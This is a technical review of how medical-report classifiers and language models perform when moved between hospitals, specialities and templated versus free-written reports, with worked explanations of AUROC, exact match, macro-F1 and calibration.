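In *Supervised and unsupervised language modelling in Chest X-Ray radiological reports*, Drozdov, Forbes and colleagues (2020) found almost no loss of accuracy for their better models. They trained 13 classifiers on 3,856 free-written reports from the Greater Glasgow and Clyde health board, labelled "normal", "abnormal" or "unclear" (not enough information to decide). They tested the classifiers on 965 more reports from Glasgow and 465 from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

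The table gives F1 for some of the models, averaged over the three labels and weighted by each label's frequency. BERT and XLNet are transformers, the same type of network as current language models.

| Model | Glasgow | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes (word statistics) | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| LSTM, word vectors starting at random | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| LSTM, pre-trained word vectors | 0.93 | 0.91 |
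| BERT | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| XLNet | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Logistic regression and a support vector machine, another simple model, also ranked reports about equally well in both cities, with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98 for both normal and abnormal reports.

One doctor labelled both sets by the same rules, so a change of annotator can't have affected the comparison. But the Boston reports seem to have been easier. They averaged 13.4 words, compared with 33.2 in Glasgow. CheXpert, a labeller that uses hand-written rules and needs no training on local reports, separated normal from abnormal reports with an F1 of 0.81 in Glasgow and 0.92 in Boston. A clustering method fitted to unlabelled Glasgow reports also scored 0.11 higher in Boston.

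If the task became that much easier, the transformers' gain of one or two points may hide a small loss from unfamiliar wording. But a model that already scores 0.92 has less room to improve, so the size of any hidden loss is unclear.

The two LSTMs in the table have the same design and were trained on the same labelled reports, but their scores differed by 2 points in Glasgow and 34 in Boston. The better one started with word vectors that Drozdov and colleagues had computed from 495,179 unlabelled Glasgow reports. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so a classifier that has learned how "consolidation" relates to the label can also handle a related word that no labelled report contained. The method, fastText, also builds its vectors from pieces of words, so spelling variants such as "oedema" and "edema" get similar vectors. They think this contributed to the good results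 in Boston.

A hospital that tested both LSTMs only on its own reports would have had little reason to prefer the pre-trained one. In-house scores are therefore a poor guide to which of two models will perform better on other hospitals' reports.

Results for the unclear reports were much worse, at least for the simpler models. The support vector machine had an AUROC of 0.86 for this label in Glasgow, but in Boston all five non-neural models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, about what random guessing would achieve. An LSTM with an attention mechanism, which weights some words more heavily than others, fell from 0.88 to 0.67. XLNet rose from 0.80 to 0.83.

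Only nine of the Boston reports were unclear, so each of these scores has a margin of error of nearly ±0.2. The support vector machine's drop is still large enough to be real, but for XLNet we can say only that there is no sign of a loss. Nine reports out of 465 also have almost no effect on the overall F1, so a hospital that cared about unclear reports could have missed the problem if it had read only the table above.

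The good results fit those of Wood and colleagues, whose classifier was about as accurate at one London hospital trust as at another. In both studies, the main task was to classify scans as normal or not, and a report usually indicates this in several places. A classifier that misses one unfamiliar phrase can therefore still label the scan correctly from the rest of the report. Labels for individual findings, by contrast, often depend on a single phrase.

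### Common and rare cancers

A classifier can keep nearly all of its overall accuracy while getting much worse at rare labels. In *Class Imbalance in Out-of-Distribution Datasets*, De Angeli, Gao and colleagues (2022) used about two million pathology reports from seven American cancer registries. They trained a convolutional neural network, which detects short sequences of words, on six registries at a time, leaving each registry out once. They then compared its scores on unseen reports from those six with its scores on the seventh.

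The network chose one of 645 codes for the type of tumour and one of 327 for its exact site. Accuracy fell by up to 3.5% for tumour type and 5.6% for site. Macro-F1, the equally weighted average of all the labels' F1 scores, fell by up to 14.0% for tumour type and 15.8% for site.

For one variant, trained after the team had discarded many reports on common cancers, accuracy on tumour type fell from 68.9% to 67.1% and macro-F1 from 0.454 to 0.381, averaged over the seven registries.

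The two measures differ because some tumour types are much more common than others. The ten most common account for 62.8% of the reports, while 31 types occur only once in the collection. Accuracy therefore depends mostly on the common types, and macro-F1 mostly on the rare ones.

De Angeli and colleagues compared how often each tumour type occurred in one left-out registry and in the other six. The common types had similar frequencies, but the rare ones differed substantially. Such label shift can cause errors even without a change in wording, because a network tends to predict the label that was more common in training when the text is ambiguous. If a registry has many cases of a type that was rare in the training registries, the network will tend to miss them.

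The team attributes part of the loss to these differences. It suggests that vocabulary specific to individual registries may also contribute, but it didn't test this. The small drop in accuracy is consistent with a modest effect of wording, at least for common cancers. Training on six registries would have reduced that effect, since each registry collects reports from different laboratories and the training data therefore included many of their writing habits.

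Efforts to improve classification of rare labels helped much more on registries used in training than on a new one. De Angeli and colleagues trained a network first on the less common labels and then on everything, with heavier penalties for mistakes on rare ones. For tumour type, this raised macro-F1 by about 10 points on the six training registries but by only about 2 on the new one. For tumour site, the gains were about 9 points and 0.2 points. The team suspects that the network partly memorised the few examples it had of each rare cancer.

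### A new speciality or a new hospital

In a 2023 paper on epilepsy patients' clinic notes, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested the effect of a change in author speciality separately from that of a change in hospital. They had trained BERT-style models on 700 notes by the university's epilepsy specialists to classify each patient as seizure-free, still having seizures, or impossible to classify from the note.

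The researchers then tested the models, without further training, on notes by other neurologists and other doctors at the same institution, and on notes by epilepsy specialists at the University of Michigan. Each new set had 100 notes. The table shows how closely the models agreed with human labels, on a scale from 0 to 1, for these new sets and for 300 unseen notes by the Pennsylvania specialists.

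| Authors of the notes | Change in agreement | Seizure-free | Having seizures | Impossible to classify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, epilepsy specialists | baseline | 30% | 62% | 8% |
| Pennsylvania, other neurologists | −0.17 | 33% | 47% | 20% |
| Pennsylvania, other doctors | −0.29 | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| Michigan, epilepsy specialists | −0.12 | 23% | 63% | 14% |

Accuracy fell more when the reports' authors were from a different speciality at the same institution than when they were from the same speciality at a different institution. "Another hospital" is therefore too crude a description of a shift, and a classifier may need checking even before another department in the same hospital uses it.

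Some of the loss may come from the mix of patients rather than the writing. If a model correctly labels a share $r_y$ of the notes in each category $y$, and the category makes up a share $P(y)$ of all notes, its accuracy is

$$A = \sum_y P(y)\,r_y$$

Suppose the model correctly classifies 85% of the seizure-free notes, 90% of the notes on patients with seizures and 50% of the notes that are impossible to classify. These three figures are invented, but the frequencies in the table are real. The model's accuracy would be 0.85 on the specialists' notes, 0.80 on the other neurologists', 0.75 on the other doctors' and 0.83 on the Michigan notes. This calculation keeps every $r_y$ the same, so it excludes the effect of differences in writing. With these figures, the change in the mix of categories would account for more than a third of the loss on the other doctors' notes and about a sixth of the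 loss in Michigan. The true shares depend on the model's real accuracy in each category.

The researchers also measured how closely each note resembled the training notes. The models tended to make mistakes on less similar notes, and for seizure freedom, similarity in the text around the key sentence mattered more than similarity in the key sentence itself. This makes sense for a cardiologist's note, which might mention epilepsy in one line and then discuss the heart at length, so that it differs in subject matter as much as in style. Human readers also had slightly more trouble with notes by doctors who weren't neurologists. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.74 on those notes, compared with 0.82 on notes from each of the two groups of neurologists.

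Formatting may explain much of the loss in Michigan. The models could process only about 1,500 characters, so a program first extracted the section on the patient's recent history. Some Michigan notes had no heading for this section, so the researchers adapted the program to search for phrases such as "the patient was last seen". Even then, only 85% of the extracted passages contained all the correct information. For many of the remaining notes, the models could not have extracted the full answer, however well they handled the wording.

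On two other tasks, the models did almost as well with the same Michigan notes as they did in Pennsylvania. When they extracted the phrase that described how often seizures occurred, they agreed with a human reviewer on 89% of the notes, compared with 90% in Pennsylvania. For the date of the last seizure, they agreed on 87%, compared with 88%.

Within Pennsylvania, the models scored higher at extracting seizure frequency from notes by non-specialists than from notes by neurology specialists. This was because only 7% of the non-specialists' notes gave a frequency, compared with 36% of the specialists', and the models were good at recognising when there was nothing to extract. When a note did give a frequency, they did worse than on the specialists' notes. A change in the mix of notes can therefore hide a loss of accuracy as well as exaggerate one.

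### Newer language models

Most of these classifiers learned from little or no text beyond their training reports. Current models have learned from far more. In the Glasgow results, pre-training mattered most on the unfamiliar reports, which is a reason to expect current models to lose less accuracy. However, none of the studies above tested a prompted or fine-tuned language model from 2025 or 2026.

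Two recent studies tested newer systems across hospitals, but both systems wrote reports instead of labelling them. *Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI* tested a system that drafts a report from a new scan and the patient's previous report. On 800 pairs of scans from an outside group of patients, its score for clinical content fell by about 9%, from 0.384 to 0.351. Its score for matching exact wording fell by a larger proportion, much as in George and colleagues' test on jaw scans. This pattern suggests that classifiers that have learned to recognise clinical content may lose less accuracy at a new hospital than those that depend on particular phrases.

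*From Prompt Optimization to Multi-Dimensional Credibility Evaluation* (2025) tested two large language models, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, on writing Chinese liver MRI reports for 1,009 cases from a second hospital. With prompts written for the first hospital, the models scored between 0.615 and 0.691 on the study's own credibility measure. The researchers then adapted the prompt's terminology and replaced its example reports with 25 from the second hospital. They concluded that such changes produce high-quality reports at low cost. A prompted model can thus adapt to another hospital's reporting style without retraining, but someone still has to supply the local terms and examples. The scores rate generated reports, so they can't be converted into a loss of labelling accuracy.

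The Emory study is more relevant because it trained recent models on synthetic reports and tested them on real ones. However, synthetic reports aren't the same as the templated reports of a working department.

### What it would take to isolate writing style

The published scores don't show how much of these losses comes from writing style, because none of these studies tested a template-trained classifier on free-written reports of the same cases.

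In such an experiment, radiologists would report the same scans twice, once in the template and once in their own words, with enough time in between that they don't repeat themselves. Researchers would train a classifier on templated reports about other patients and test it on both versions. Both versions would cover the same patients, with the same diseases at the same frequencies, so any difference in score would have to come from how the radiologists wrote the reports.

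As in the study by Wood and colleagues, the experiment would need one set of labels for what the scan shows and another for what a careful human reader can learn from each version of the report. Comparing the two would separate information the radiologist omitted from wording the classifier misunderstood, and better training could help only with the wording.

A second classifier, trained on free-written reports about other patients, would serve as a reference, as the local classifiers did in Lausanne and Geneva. If it also did worse on the free-written versions, part of the loss would come from free writing being harder to classify, whatever the training data. The loss caused by training on templates would be only the gap between the two classifiers on those versions.

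Using a language model to rewrite templated reports as free prose would keep the findings fixed and be cheaper than having radiologists report every scan twice. But the rewritten reports would have the language model's writing style instead of a clinician's, and a model given a complete template would probably include the normal findings that a busy radiologist skips.

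## Why exact match and ranking scores disagree

A classifier can rank reports well and still get many of their labels wrong. *Machine learning and natural language processing methods to identify ischemic stroke* tested a neural network on radiology reports from outside the population it was developed on. Its AUROC for stroke was 0.92, but it wrongly flagged 25% of the reports without a stroke, compared with 13% in the original population. For strokes in the area supplied by the middle cerebral artery, its AUROC was 0.89 and its false alarm rate rose from 9% to 30%.

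AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while exact match also depends on the decision thresholds. No study seems to report both measures for a move from templated to free-written reports. The closest is the Emory study, in which Mansuri and colleagues trained classifiers on either real or synthetic reports and tested them all on real ones.

### How the measures work

Suppose a classifier labels $n$ reports for $K$ findings. For report $i$ and finding $k$, let $y_{ik}$ be the correct label (1 for present, 0 for absent), $\hat{y}_{ik}$ the classifier's label and $s_{ik}$ its probability. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

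Per-label accuracy, which some papers call Hamming accuracy, is the share of individual labels that are right:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_{ik} = y_{ik}]$$

Exact match gives credit for a report only if all $K$ labels are right:

$$\text{EM} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_{ik} = y_{ik}\ \text{for every}\ k]$$

F1 for a single label uses the number of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN). Macro-F1 is the plain average over labels:

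$$F1_k = \frac{2\,TP_k}{2\,TP_k + FP_k + FN_k}, \qquad \text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}F1_k$$

F1 doesn't count correct negatives, so a classifier can't get a good score by recognising that a rare finding is absent. Micro-F1 adds up the counts for all labels before calculating a single F1, which gives common labels more influence.

AUROC compares every positive report with every negative one. If $P_k$ is the set of reports that have finding $k$ and $N_k$ the set of those that don't, then

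$$\text{AUROC}_k = \frac{1}{|P_k|\,|N_k|}\sum_{i \in P_k}\sum_{j \in N_k}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_{ik} > s_{jk}] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_{ik} = s_{jk}]\right)$$

Macro-AUROC is the average of these values over the labels.

The measures can differ widely on the Emory test set, which has 100 reports and four labels for the age of a bleed. The labels are positive in 40, 5, 6 and 11 reports. A program that answered "no" to everything would get 338 of the 400 labels right, an accuracy of 84.5%. Its exact match would be at least 38%, because the 62 positive labels can belong to at most 62 reports. Its macro-F1 would be 0, and its AUROC would be 0.5, because every positive report would tie with every negative one.

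Easy negatives also raise the accuracy of real labellers. *Who labels best?* tested a program with hand-written rules on CT reports about pulmonary embolism. It got 98.5% of items right, but its F1 was only 0.81. Radiologists who did the same job scored 99.5% and 0.92. If each item is a yes or no, these figures imply that only 3% to 4% of items were positive. The program's high accuracy obscured a weakness in handling free writing, since its errors were mostly in fields where radiologists had added free text or departed from the template's wording.

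Macro-F1 depends on how researchers treat labels that never occur in the test data. In *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (2026), the best of four models scored 4.7 out of 100 averaged over all labels and 14.0 averaged over only those with at least one positive case. The ratio suggests about two-thirds of the labels had no positive case and counted as zero. Two papers can therefore report very different macro-F1 scores for equally good classifiers.

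### How errors add up across labels

Let $e_k$ be the share of reports on which label $k$ is wrong. A report fails exact match if any of its labels is wrong. The share of failed reports is at least as large as the largest $e_k$, because every report with that label wrong fails. It can't be larger than the sum of all the $e_k$, and it reaches that sum only if no report has more than one error. This gives

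$$\max\Big(0,\ 1 - \sum_{k} e_k\Big)\ \le\ \text{EM}\ \le\ 1 - \max_k e_k$$

If errors on different labels are independent, exact match is the product of the per-label accuracies, $\prod_k (1 - e_k)$. The table applies these formulas to 14 labels with equal accuracy.

| Accuracy of each label | Lowest possible exact match | Exact match with independent errors | Highest possible exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
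| 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.90 |

If errors are independent, a 4-point drop in each label's accuracy, from 0.99 to 0.95, lowers exact match by 38 points. A moderate loss at a new hospital can therefore look much more severe when measured by exact match.

Errors often aren't independent, though. If one radiologist's style is unfamiliar, a classifier may get several findings wrong in each of their reports and few wrong in anyone else's. More reports would then be fully correct than if the errors were independent.

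Even a very accurate labeller's exact match score can vary widely depending on how its errors are distributed. In *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development*, OpenAI's GPT-4o read reports on X-rays of the clavicle, elbow and thumb and marked each finding as present, absent or uncertain. It got 60,618 of 61,488 labels right, or 98.6%. The test sets covered 2,271 examinations, with about 27 labels each. If the 870 errors all fell in different examinations, only 62% of the examinations would be fully correct. If the errors fell in as few examinations as possible, the figure would be around 99%, and if they were independent, it would be about 68%. A hospital that wants to know a labeller's exact match score therefore has to count the fully correct examinations.

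Exact match can also become useless for choosing a model when the list of labels is long. The four models in *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* had micro-F1 scores between 37.7 and 42.0, but none had an exact match above 0.1%. Some were better than others at finding the right labels, but they almost never got the complete set right for a text.

### Why AUROC can't detect a bad threshold

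Suppose a classifier assigns probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35 to three reports that are positive for pneumothorax, and 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02 to three that are negative. Every positive report scores higher than every negative one, so the AUROC is 1. But at a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels all six reports negative, so its recall is 0 and half of its labels are wrong. At a threshold of 0.2, all six labels would be right.

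The AUROC is the same in both cases because it does not depend on a threshold. It also stays the same when a strictly increasing function $g$ is applied to the scores, since $g(s_i) > g(s_j)$ exactly when $s_i > s_j$. For instance, squaring the six probabilities would make them all smaller but leave their order unchanged.

Template-trained classifiers could have this problem. If the headings in the training reports added 1.5 to the logit for every label, every logit would be 1.5 lower on reports without headings. In the invented example of report A, the logit for pleural effusion would fall from 0.4 to −1.1 and its probability from 0.60 to 0.25, so the classifier would miss the effusion. The AUROC among the free-written reports would be the same as with the headings, because all of them would have lost the same amount.

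In practice, the change is unlikely to be so even. Losing a set phrase might lower the scores of some positive reports but not others, which would change the ranking of the reports and therefore the AUROC.

An AUROC of 1 means some threshold perfectly separates the positive reports from the negative ones, but it doesn't identify that threshold. A hospital would need its own labelled reports to find it, or to refit the probabilities so the old threshold works again.

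### Real and synthetic training reports at Emory

Mansuri and colleagues wanted a model that a hospital could run on its own computers to determine the age of bleeding inside the skull from head CT reports. The four labels were acute, subacute, chronic and acute-on-chronic (new bleeding on top of old), and a report could have several or none.

All the models started from Gemma-3-12B, a Google language model whose weights anyone can download, but they differed in their training data and the form of their output. For the training data, GPT-4o either labelled 2,000 real reports or wrote 2,000 synthetic ones, with 500 for each type of bleeding in both cases. It received three real reports as examples for each synthetic report it wrote. Some models gave probabilities through a final layer, called a classification head, while the others wrote only "Yes" or "No" for each label.

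The team trained each of the four combinations on 200, 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 reports, which produced 20 models. It also tested GPT-4o and the original Gemma without further training. Three senior radiologists had independently labelled the 100 test reports, and the team had resolved their disagreements.

The table gives the results for the largest training size. The last column shows how many of the 19 reports without bleeding received at least one false label.

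| Model | Training reports | Macro-F1 | Exact match | Macro-AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | none | 0.850 | 0.86 | – | 0 of 19 |
| Gemma, Yes/No answers | real | 0.845 | 0.85 | – | 0 of 19 |
| Gemma, classification head | real | 0.792 | 0.75 | 0.968 | 4 of 19 |
| Gemma, original | none | 0.667 | 0.66 | – | 1 of 19 |
| Gemma, Yes/No answers | synthetic | 0.645 | 0.58 | – | 2 of 19 |
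| Gemma, classification head | synthetic | 0.635 | 0.54 | 0.923 | 8 of 19 |

The source of the training reports affected macro-F1 more than the output format did. Switching from synthetic to real reports raised macro-F1 by 0.157 for the classification head and by 0.200 for the Yes/No models. Switching from a classification head to Yes/No answers raised macro-F1 by 0.054 with real reports and 0.011 with synthetic ones, and only the gain with real reports was statistically significant.

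The per-label F1 scores explain some of the differences between the columns. The original Gemma's score for acute-on-chronic bleeding comes from its published average.

| Label | Positive test reports | GPT-4o | Yes/No, real | Head, real | Original Gemma | Yes/No, synthetic | Head, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute | 40 | 0.920 | 0.920 | 0.857 | 0.864 | 0.800 | 0.705 |
| Subacute | 5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.909 | 0.471 | 0.500 | 0.533 |
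| Chronic | 6 | 0.480 | 0.462 | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.324 | 0.400 |
| Acute-on-chronic | 11 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.957 | 0.900 |

The classification head trained on synthetic reports scored only 0.032 lower than the original Gemma on macro-F1, but 12 points lower on exact match. It did slightly better on subacute and chronic bleeding and much worse on acute bleeding. Macro-F1 gives the five subacute cases as much weight as the 40 acute ones, so the gains nearly made up for the losses. The gains could not make up for the losses in exact match, because mistakes about acute bleeding made many more reports count as wrong.

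The two measures also led to different conclusions about whether the classification head trained on real reports was better than the original Gemma. The confidence interval for the difference in macro-F1 was 0.052 to 0.204, which excludes zero, but the 9-point difference in exact match could have been due to chance ($p = 0.108$ in a test on the number of fully correct reports).

Two statements in the paper don't fit its own numbers. The first is that every model found all the acute bleeds, with a precision between 0.78 and 0.85. That would give each model an F1 of at least 0.876, but four of the six scored lower. The second is that neither synthetic approach beat the original Gemma at any training size, yet the classification head trained on 1,000 synthetic reports has a macro-F1 of 0.735, compared with Gemma's 0.667. The confidence interval for the head's score (0.563 to 0.837) is too wide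 to show a real advantage. Still, the head is unstable, since its score drops to 0.635 with 2,000 reports, and the headline comparison uses that lower score.

### How much of the Emory gap came from thresholds

The classification heads gave probabilities, so Mansuri and colleagues could change the thresholds. For each label, they chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on 100 separate validation reports, then applied it to the test reports.

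| Measure | Trained on real reports | Trained on synthetic reports | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-AUROC | 0.968 | 0.923 | 0.045 |
| Exact match, threshold 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Exact match, tuned thresholds | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| Macro-F1, threshold 0.5 | 0.792 | 0.635 | 0.157 |
| Macro-F1, tuned thresholds | 0.771 | 0.671 | 0.100 |

Tuning the thresholds closed 11 points of the 21-point exact-match gap between the two models, so about half of the gap came from thresholds. Nearly all of the improvement was in the model trained on synthetic reports. Its best threshold for acute bleeding was 0.95, which means it had been giving high probabilities to many reports without an acute bleed.

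Thresholds account for less of the gap in macro-F1. That gap shrank by 0.057, or 36%, and 0.021 of that came from the other model getting worse. The best thresholds for one set of 100 reports may not be the best for another, especially for labels with few positive cases.

Ranking accounts for only part of the remaining 10 points of exact match. The team chose thresholds to maximise F1 for each label, and different thresholds might have got every label right in more reports. But the ranking was also worse than it first appears from the AUROCs. On average, the model trained on synthetic reports put 7.7% of the pairs in the wrong order, more than twice the other model's 3.2%.

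These results are only a rough guide to what would happen with templated reports. GPT-4o based the synthetic reports on real ones instead of a template, so they may be more varied than templated reports, or differ from real ones in ways that templated reports don't. GPT-4o also supplied the labels for these reports, so some of the loss may come from reports that didn't match their labels rather than from the wording. Mansuri and colleagues say that other ways of generating reports might work better.

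A hospital's full set of templated reports would also include many normal scans, which the Emory training sets lacked. The test reports all came from one institution, and only five were subacute cases, so each one changes recall for that label by 20 percentage points. The comparison still shows that a change in training data can shift both thresholds and ranking, and that a modest drop in AUROC can accompany a large drop in exact match.

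### Rare findings

A rare label can have a high AUROC even when the classifier never assigns it. *medBERT.de* (Bressem, Papaioannou et al., 2023) trained a German version of BERT on 4.7 million medical documents and compared it with other models. In one test, the models labeled chest CT reports from a German hospital for 23 findings.

Aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, appeared in one training report and two test reports. A multilingual version of BERT had an AUROC of 0.994 for it and an F1 of 0. The published AUROCs imply that there were about 500 test reports, which gives roughly 1,000 pairs of one report with a dissection and one without. The model scored the wrong report higher in only about six of those pairs. It therefore ranked both dissection reports near the top, but didn't label either as a dissection.

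medBERT.de was the only one of the six models to detect a dissection, although its AUROC for dissection, 0.807, was among the lowest. It detected one of the two cases with no false positives, which gave it an F1 of 0.667. To get such a low AUROC, it must have ranked the other case below about 190 of the negative reports.

Two cases are too few to show which model is better. Tumours of the mediastinum, the space between the lungs, appeared in 22 test reports, so they provide stronger evidence. For the "deduplicated" version of medBERT.de in the table, the team removed near-identical radiology reports from the pre-training text.

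| Model | AUROC | F1 | Tumours found, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| medBERT.de, deduplicated | 0.934 | 0.083 | 1 |
| medBERT.de | 0.868 | 0.160 | 2 |
| BioGottBERT | 0.810 | 0.276 | 4 |
| GottBERT | 0.785 | 0 | 0 |
| German-MedBERT | 0.765 | 0 | 0 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.736 | 0.250 | 4 |

The model with the best ranking score found one tumour, while the model with the worst found four. Bressem and colleagues had tuned each model by AUROC, trying 100 combinations of training settings. Tuning by AUROC doesn't penalise a model for giving every tumour a probability below the threshold. All the reports in this test came from the same hospital, so AUROC and F1 can disagree even without a distribution shift.

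Over-reporting can also give a low F1. On the team's chest X-ray reports, medBERT.de found 26 of the 28 cases of pneumothorax, but only 14% of its flags were correct, which means about 157 were false alarms. Its AUROC was 0.863 and its F1 was 0.246. A higher threshold would have removed some of the false alarms. For the mediastinal tumours, a lower threshold would have found more cases.

Moving the threshold can't solve every problem with rare labels, because negative reports far outnumber positive ones. In the Emory study, the classification head trained on real reports had an AUROC of 0.947 for chronic bleeding, with six positive reports and 94 negative ones. At that AUROC, a positive report scored lower than five negative ones on average, so any threshold low enough to catch all six positives would have raised at least five false alarms. Mansuri and colleagues found that their models tended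 to confuse chronic bleeding with other dark areas on the scan, such as old strokes. GPT-4o had the highest macro-F1 but did little better on this label.

A classifier with lower specificity can have higher precision if the finding it detects is more common. In *Machine learning and natural language processing methods to identify ischemic stroke*, the network wrongly flagged 25% of the negative reports for stroke and 30% for location. But 76% of its stroke flags were correct, compared with 93% of its location flags. The published figures imply that about 47% of the outside reports were positive for stroke and 82% for location, so there were far fewer location-negative reports to flag by mistake. Precision and F1 can therefore change at a new hospital just because the finding is more or less common there, while sensitivity, specificity and AUROC stay the same.

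### Pooling reports from several hospitals

AUROC can also fall when the ranking within each hospital is perfect. Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities to reports from two hospitals:

| | Positive reports | Negative reports | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.30, 0.20 | 1 |
| Hospital B | 0.25, 0.15 | 0.05, 0.02 | 1 |
| Both together | 0.90, 0.80, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.05, 0.02 | 13/16 ≈ 0.81 |

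Pooling the reports creates 16 comparisons between a positive and a negative report. Three are in the wrong order, each with a positive report from B scored below a negative report from A: 0.25 is lower than 0.30, and 0.15 is lower than both 0.30 and 0.20. The classifier scores everything at hospital B too low, but a researcher who saw only the pooled AUROC of 0.81 might conclude that it had trouble recognising the finding. A threshold of 0.5 at A and 0.1 at B would label all eight reports correctly, while any single threshold for both hospitals would get at least two labels wrong.

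Pooling reports from different sites can also make a useless classifier look good. Suppose the classifier scores every report from a trauma centre 0.8 and every report from an outpatient clinic 0.2, and that three of four trauma reports and one of four clinic reports are positive. Within each site, all the scores are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5. The pooled AUROC is 0.75, even though the scores only distinguish one site from the other. A model that has learned to predict the diagnosis from a hospital's house style could get a good pooled score in this way.

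*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) avoids both problems. It sorted clinical texts in three languages into six diagnostic categories, calculated macro-AUROC separately for each language, and averaged the three results, so it never compared the scores of texts in different languages. The same approach works for hospitals. The average can still hide the need for a different threshold in each language or hospital, so it makes sense to also report the results at the threshold that will apply.

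### Exact match of phrases

Some papers use "exact match" for a different measure. When a program extracts phrases from a report instead of assigning labels, an exact match means it marked precisely the same words as a human annotator.

In *A Novel Corpus of Annotated Medical Imaging Reports and Information Extraction Results*, Park, Lybarger and colleagues (2024) showed how strict exact match can be. They annotated 609 radiology reports from the University of Washington and trained models to find phrases that named lesions, other medical problems and the reasons for scans. They then scored their better model twice, once requiring its phrases to be identical to the annotated ones and once accepting any overlap.

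| Type of phrase | F1, identical phrases | F1, overlapping phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the scan | 0.749 | 0.782 |
| Lesion | 0.681 | 0.884 |
| Other medical problem | 0.765 | 0.875 |

In 279 cases, the model's phrase overlapped with the annotator's but was not identical. Park and colleagues read all of them and judged that each kept the information needed to identify the finding. In 203 cases the model's phrase was shorter, such as "lesions" instead of "hypodense lesions", and in 76 it was longer, such as "renal cell carcinoma" instead of "carcinoma".

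This judgement holds for identifying a finding but not for every purpose. One shortened phrase was "FDG activity" instead of "Mild FDG activity" (FDG is the radioactive sugar used in PET scans), and a researcher studying severity would need the word "mild". For most uses, though, the strict score of 0.681 makes the model's handling of lesions look much worse than it was.

Differences in wording don't affect a multi-label classifier's exact match score, because each label is a yes or no. The score is strict because every label must be right. It isn't comparable to an exact match score for text, even when papers use the same name for both.

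### Which measure suits which use

Exact match suits a disease registry that stores each report's labels as one record without review. It is also a sensible check before using extracted findings to train an image system. *Boosting Deep Learning for Interpretable Brain MRI Lesion Detection* used information from radiology reports to help train a model that detects brain lesions. In a check of 500 randomly chosen reports, the extraction program got everything right in 476 (95.2%).

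Exact match penalises a report with one wrong label as much as a report with ten, and a missed haemorrhage as much as a missed cyst. If a registry's staff can correct individual fields, the error rate for each label is more useful than exact match for deciding which fields to check.

AUROC is more useful before anyone has decided how the labels will be used. The *DRAGON Performance Benchmark for Clinical NLP*, which compares language models on medical text, uses it for yes-or-no tasks because different applications need different balances between sensitivity and specificity. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but a hospital knows its application and can test the classifier at the threshold it intends to use.

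A researcher who is collecting cases and will read every flagged report mainly needs to know the recall at that threshold and the number of false alarms. Mansuri and colleagues consider a tendency to over-report acute bleeding acceptable for this purpose, but say that someone should confirm the positive labels before any high-stakes use.

AUROC also can't rank models that give no probabilities. At Emory, a comparison by AUROC would have left out the study's two best labellers, GPT-4o and the Gemma model that matched it.

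Macro-F1 gives rare findings the same weight as common ones, but the average can hide a label with an F1 of 0. For each finding, the numbers of cases found, missed and wrongly flagged are more informative, particularly when a finding has only five or six cases. If a hospital only wants to count how often a finding occurs, the difference between the numbers of missed cases and false alarms matters more than their sum, because ten of each still give the right total.

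When a classifier moves from templated to free-written reports, AUROC and exact match are most useful together. If exact match falls but the AUROC for each label holds steady, the thresholds are the likely cause, and a fairly small set of labelled local reports may be enough to correct them. If the AUROC falls too, the classifier's scores separate positive from negative reports less well than before, and changing the thresholds cannot fix that.

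## What calibration can and cannot repair

A classifier is calibrated when its probabilities match how often a finding is present. With $s(x)$ as the probability for report $x$ and $Y = 1$ for a finding that is present, this means

$$P(Y = 1 \mid s(x) = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

Recalibration makes a classifier's probabilities more accurate without retraining it. It needs far fewer labelled reports than training does, so it is attractive when a classifier moves from templated to free-written reports. But it changes only the scores, so it can't give the classifier the ability to interpret a phrase such as "air-space shadowing".

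### Measuring calibration

Suppose a classifier trained on templated reports checks 100 free-written reports for pleural effusion and gives each report one of three probabilities. The figures are invented.

| Group | Reports | Stated probability | Reports with effusion | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 30 | 0.40 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
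| High | 20 | 0.90 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The classifier is underconfident here, since effusion is more common in every group than its probabilities suggest. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of reports in each group. If group $m$ has $n_m$ of the $n$ reports, a mean stated probability $\bar{p}_m$ and an observed frequency $o_m$, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,|o_m - \bar{p}_m| = 0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.20 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.095$$

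The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between each report's probability and its correct label, 1 or 0:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - y_i)^2$$

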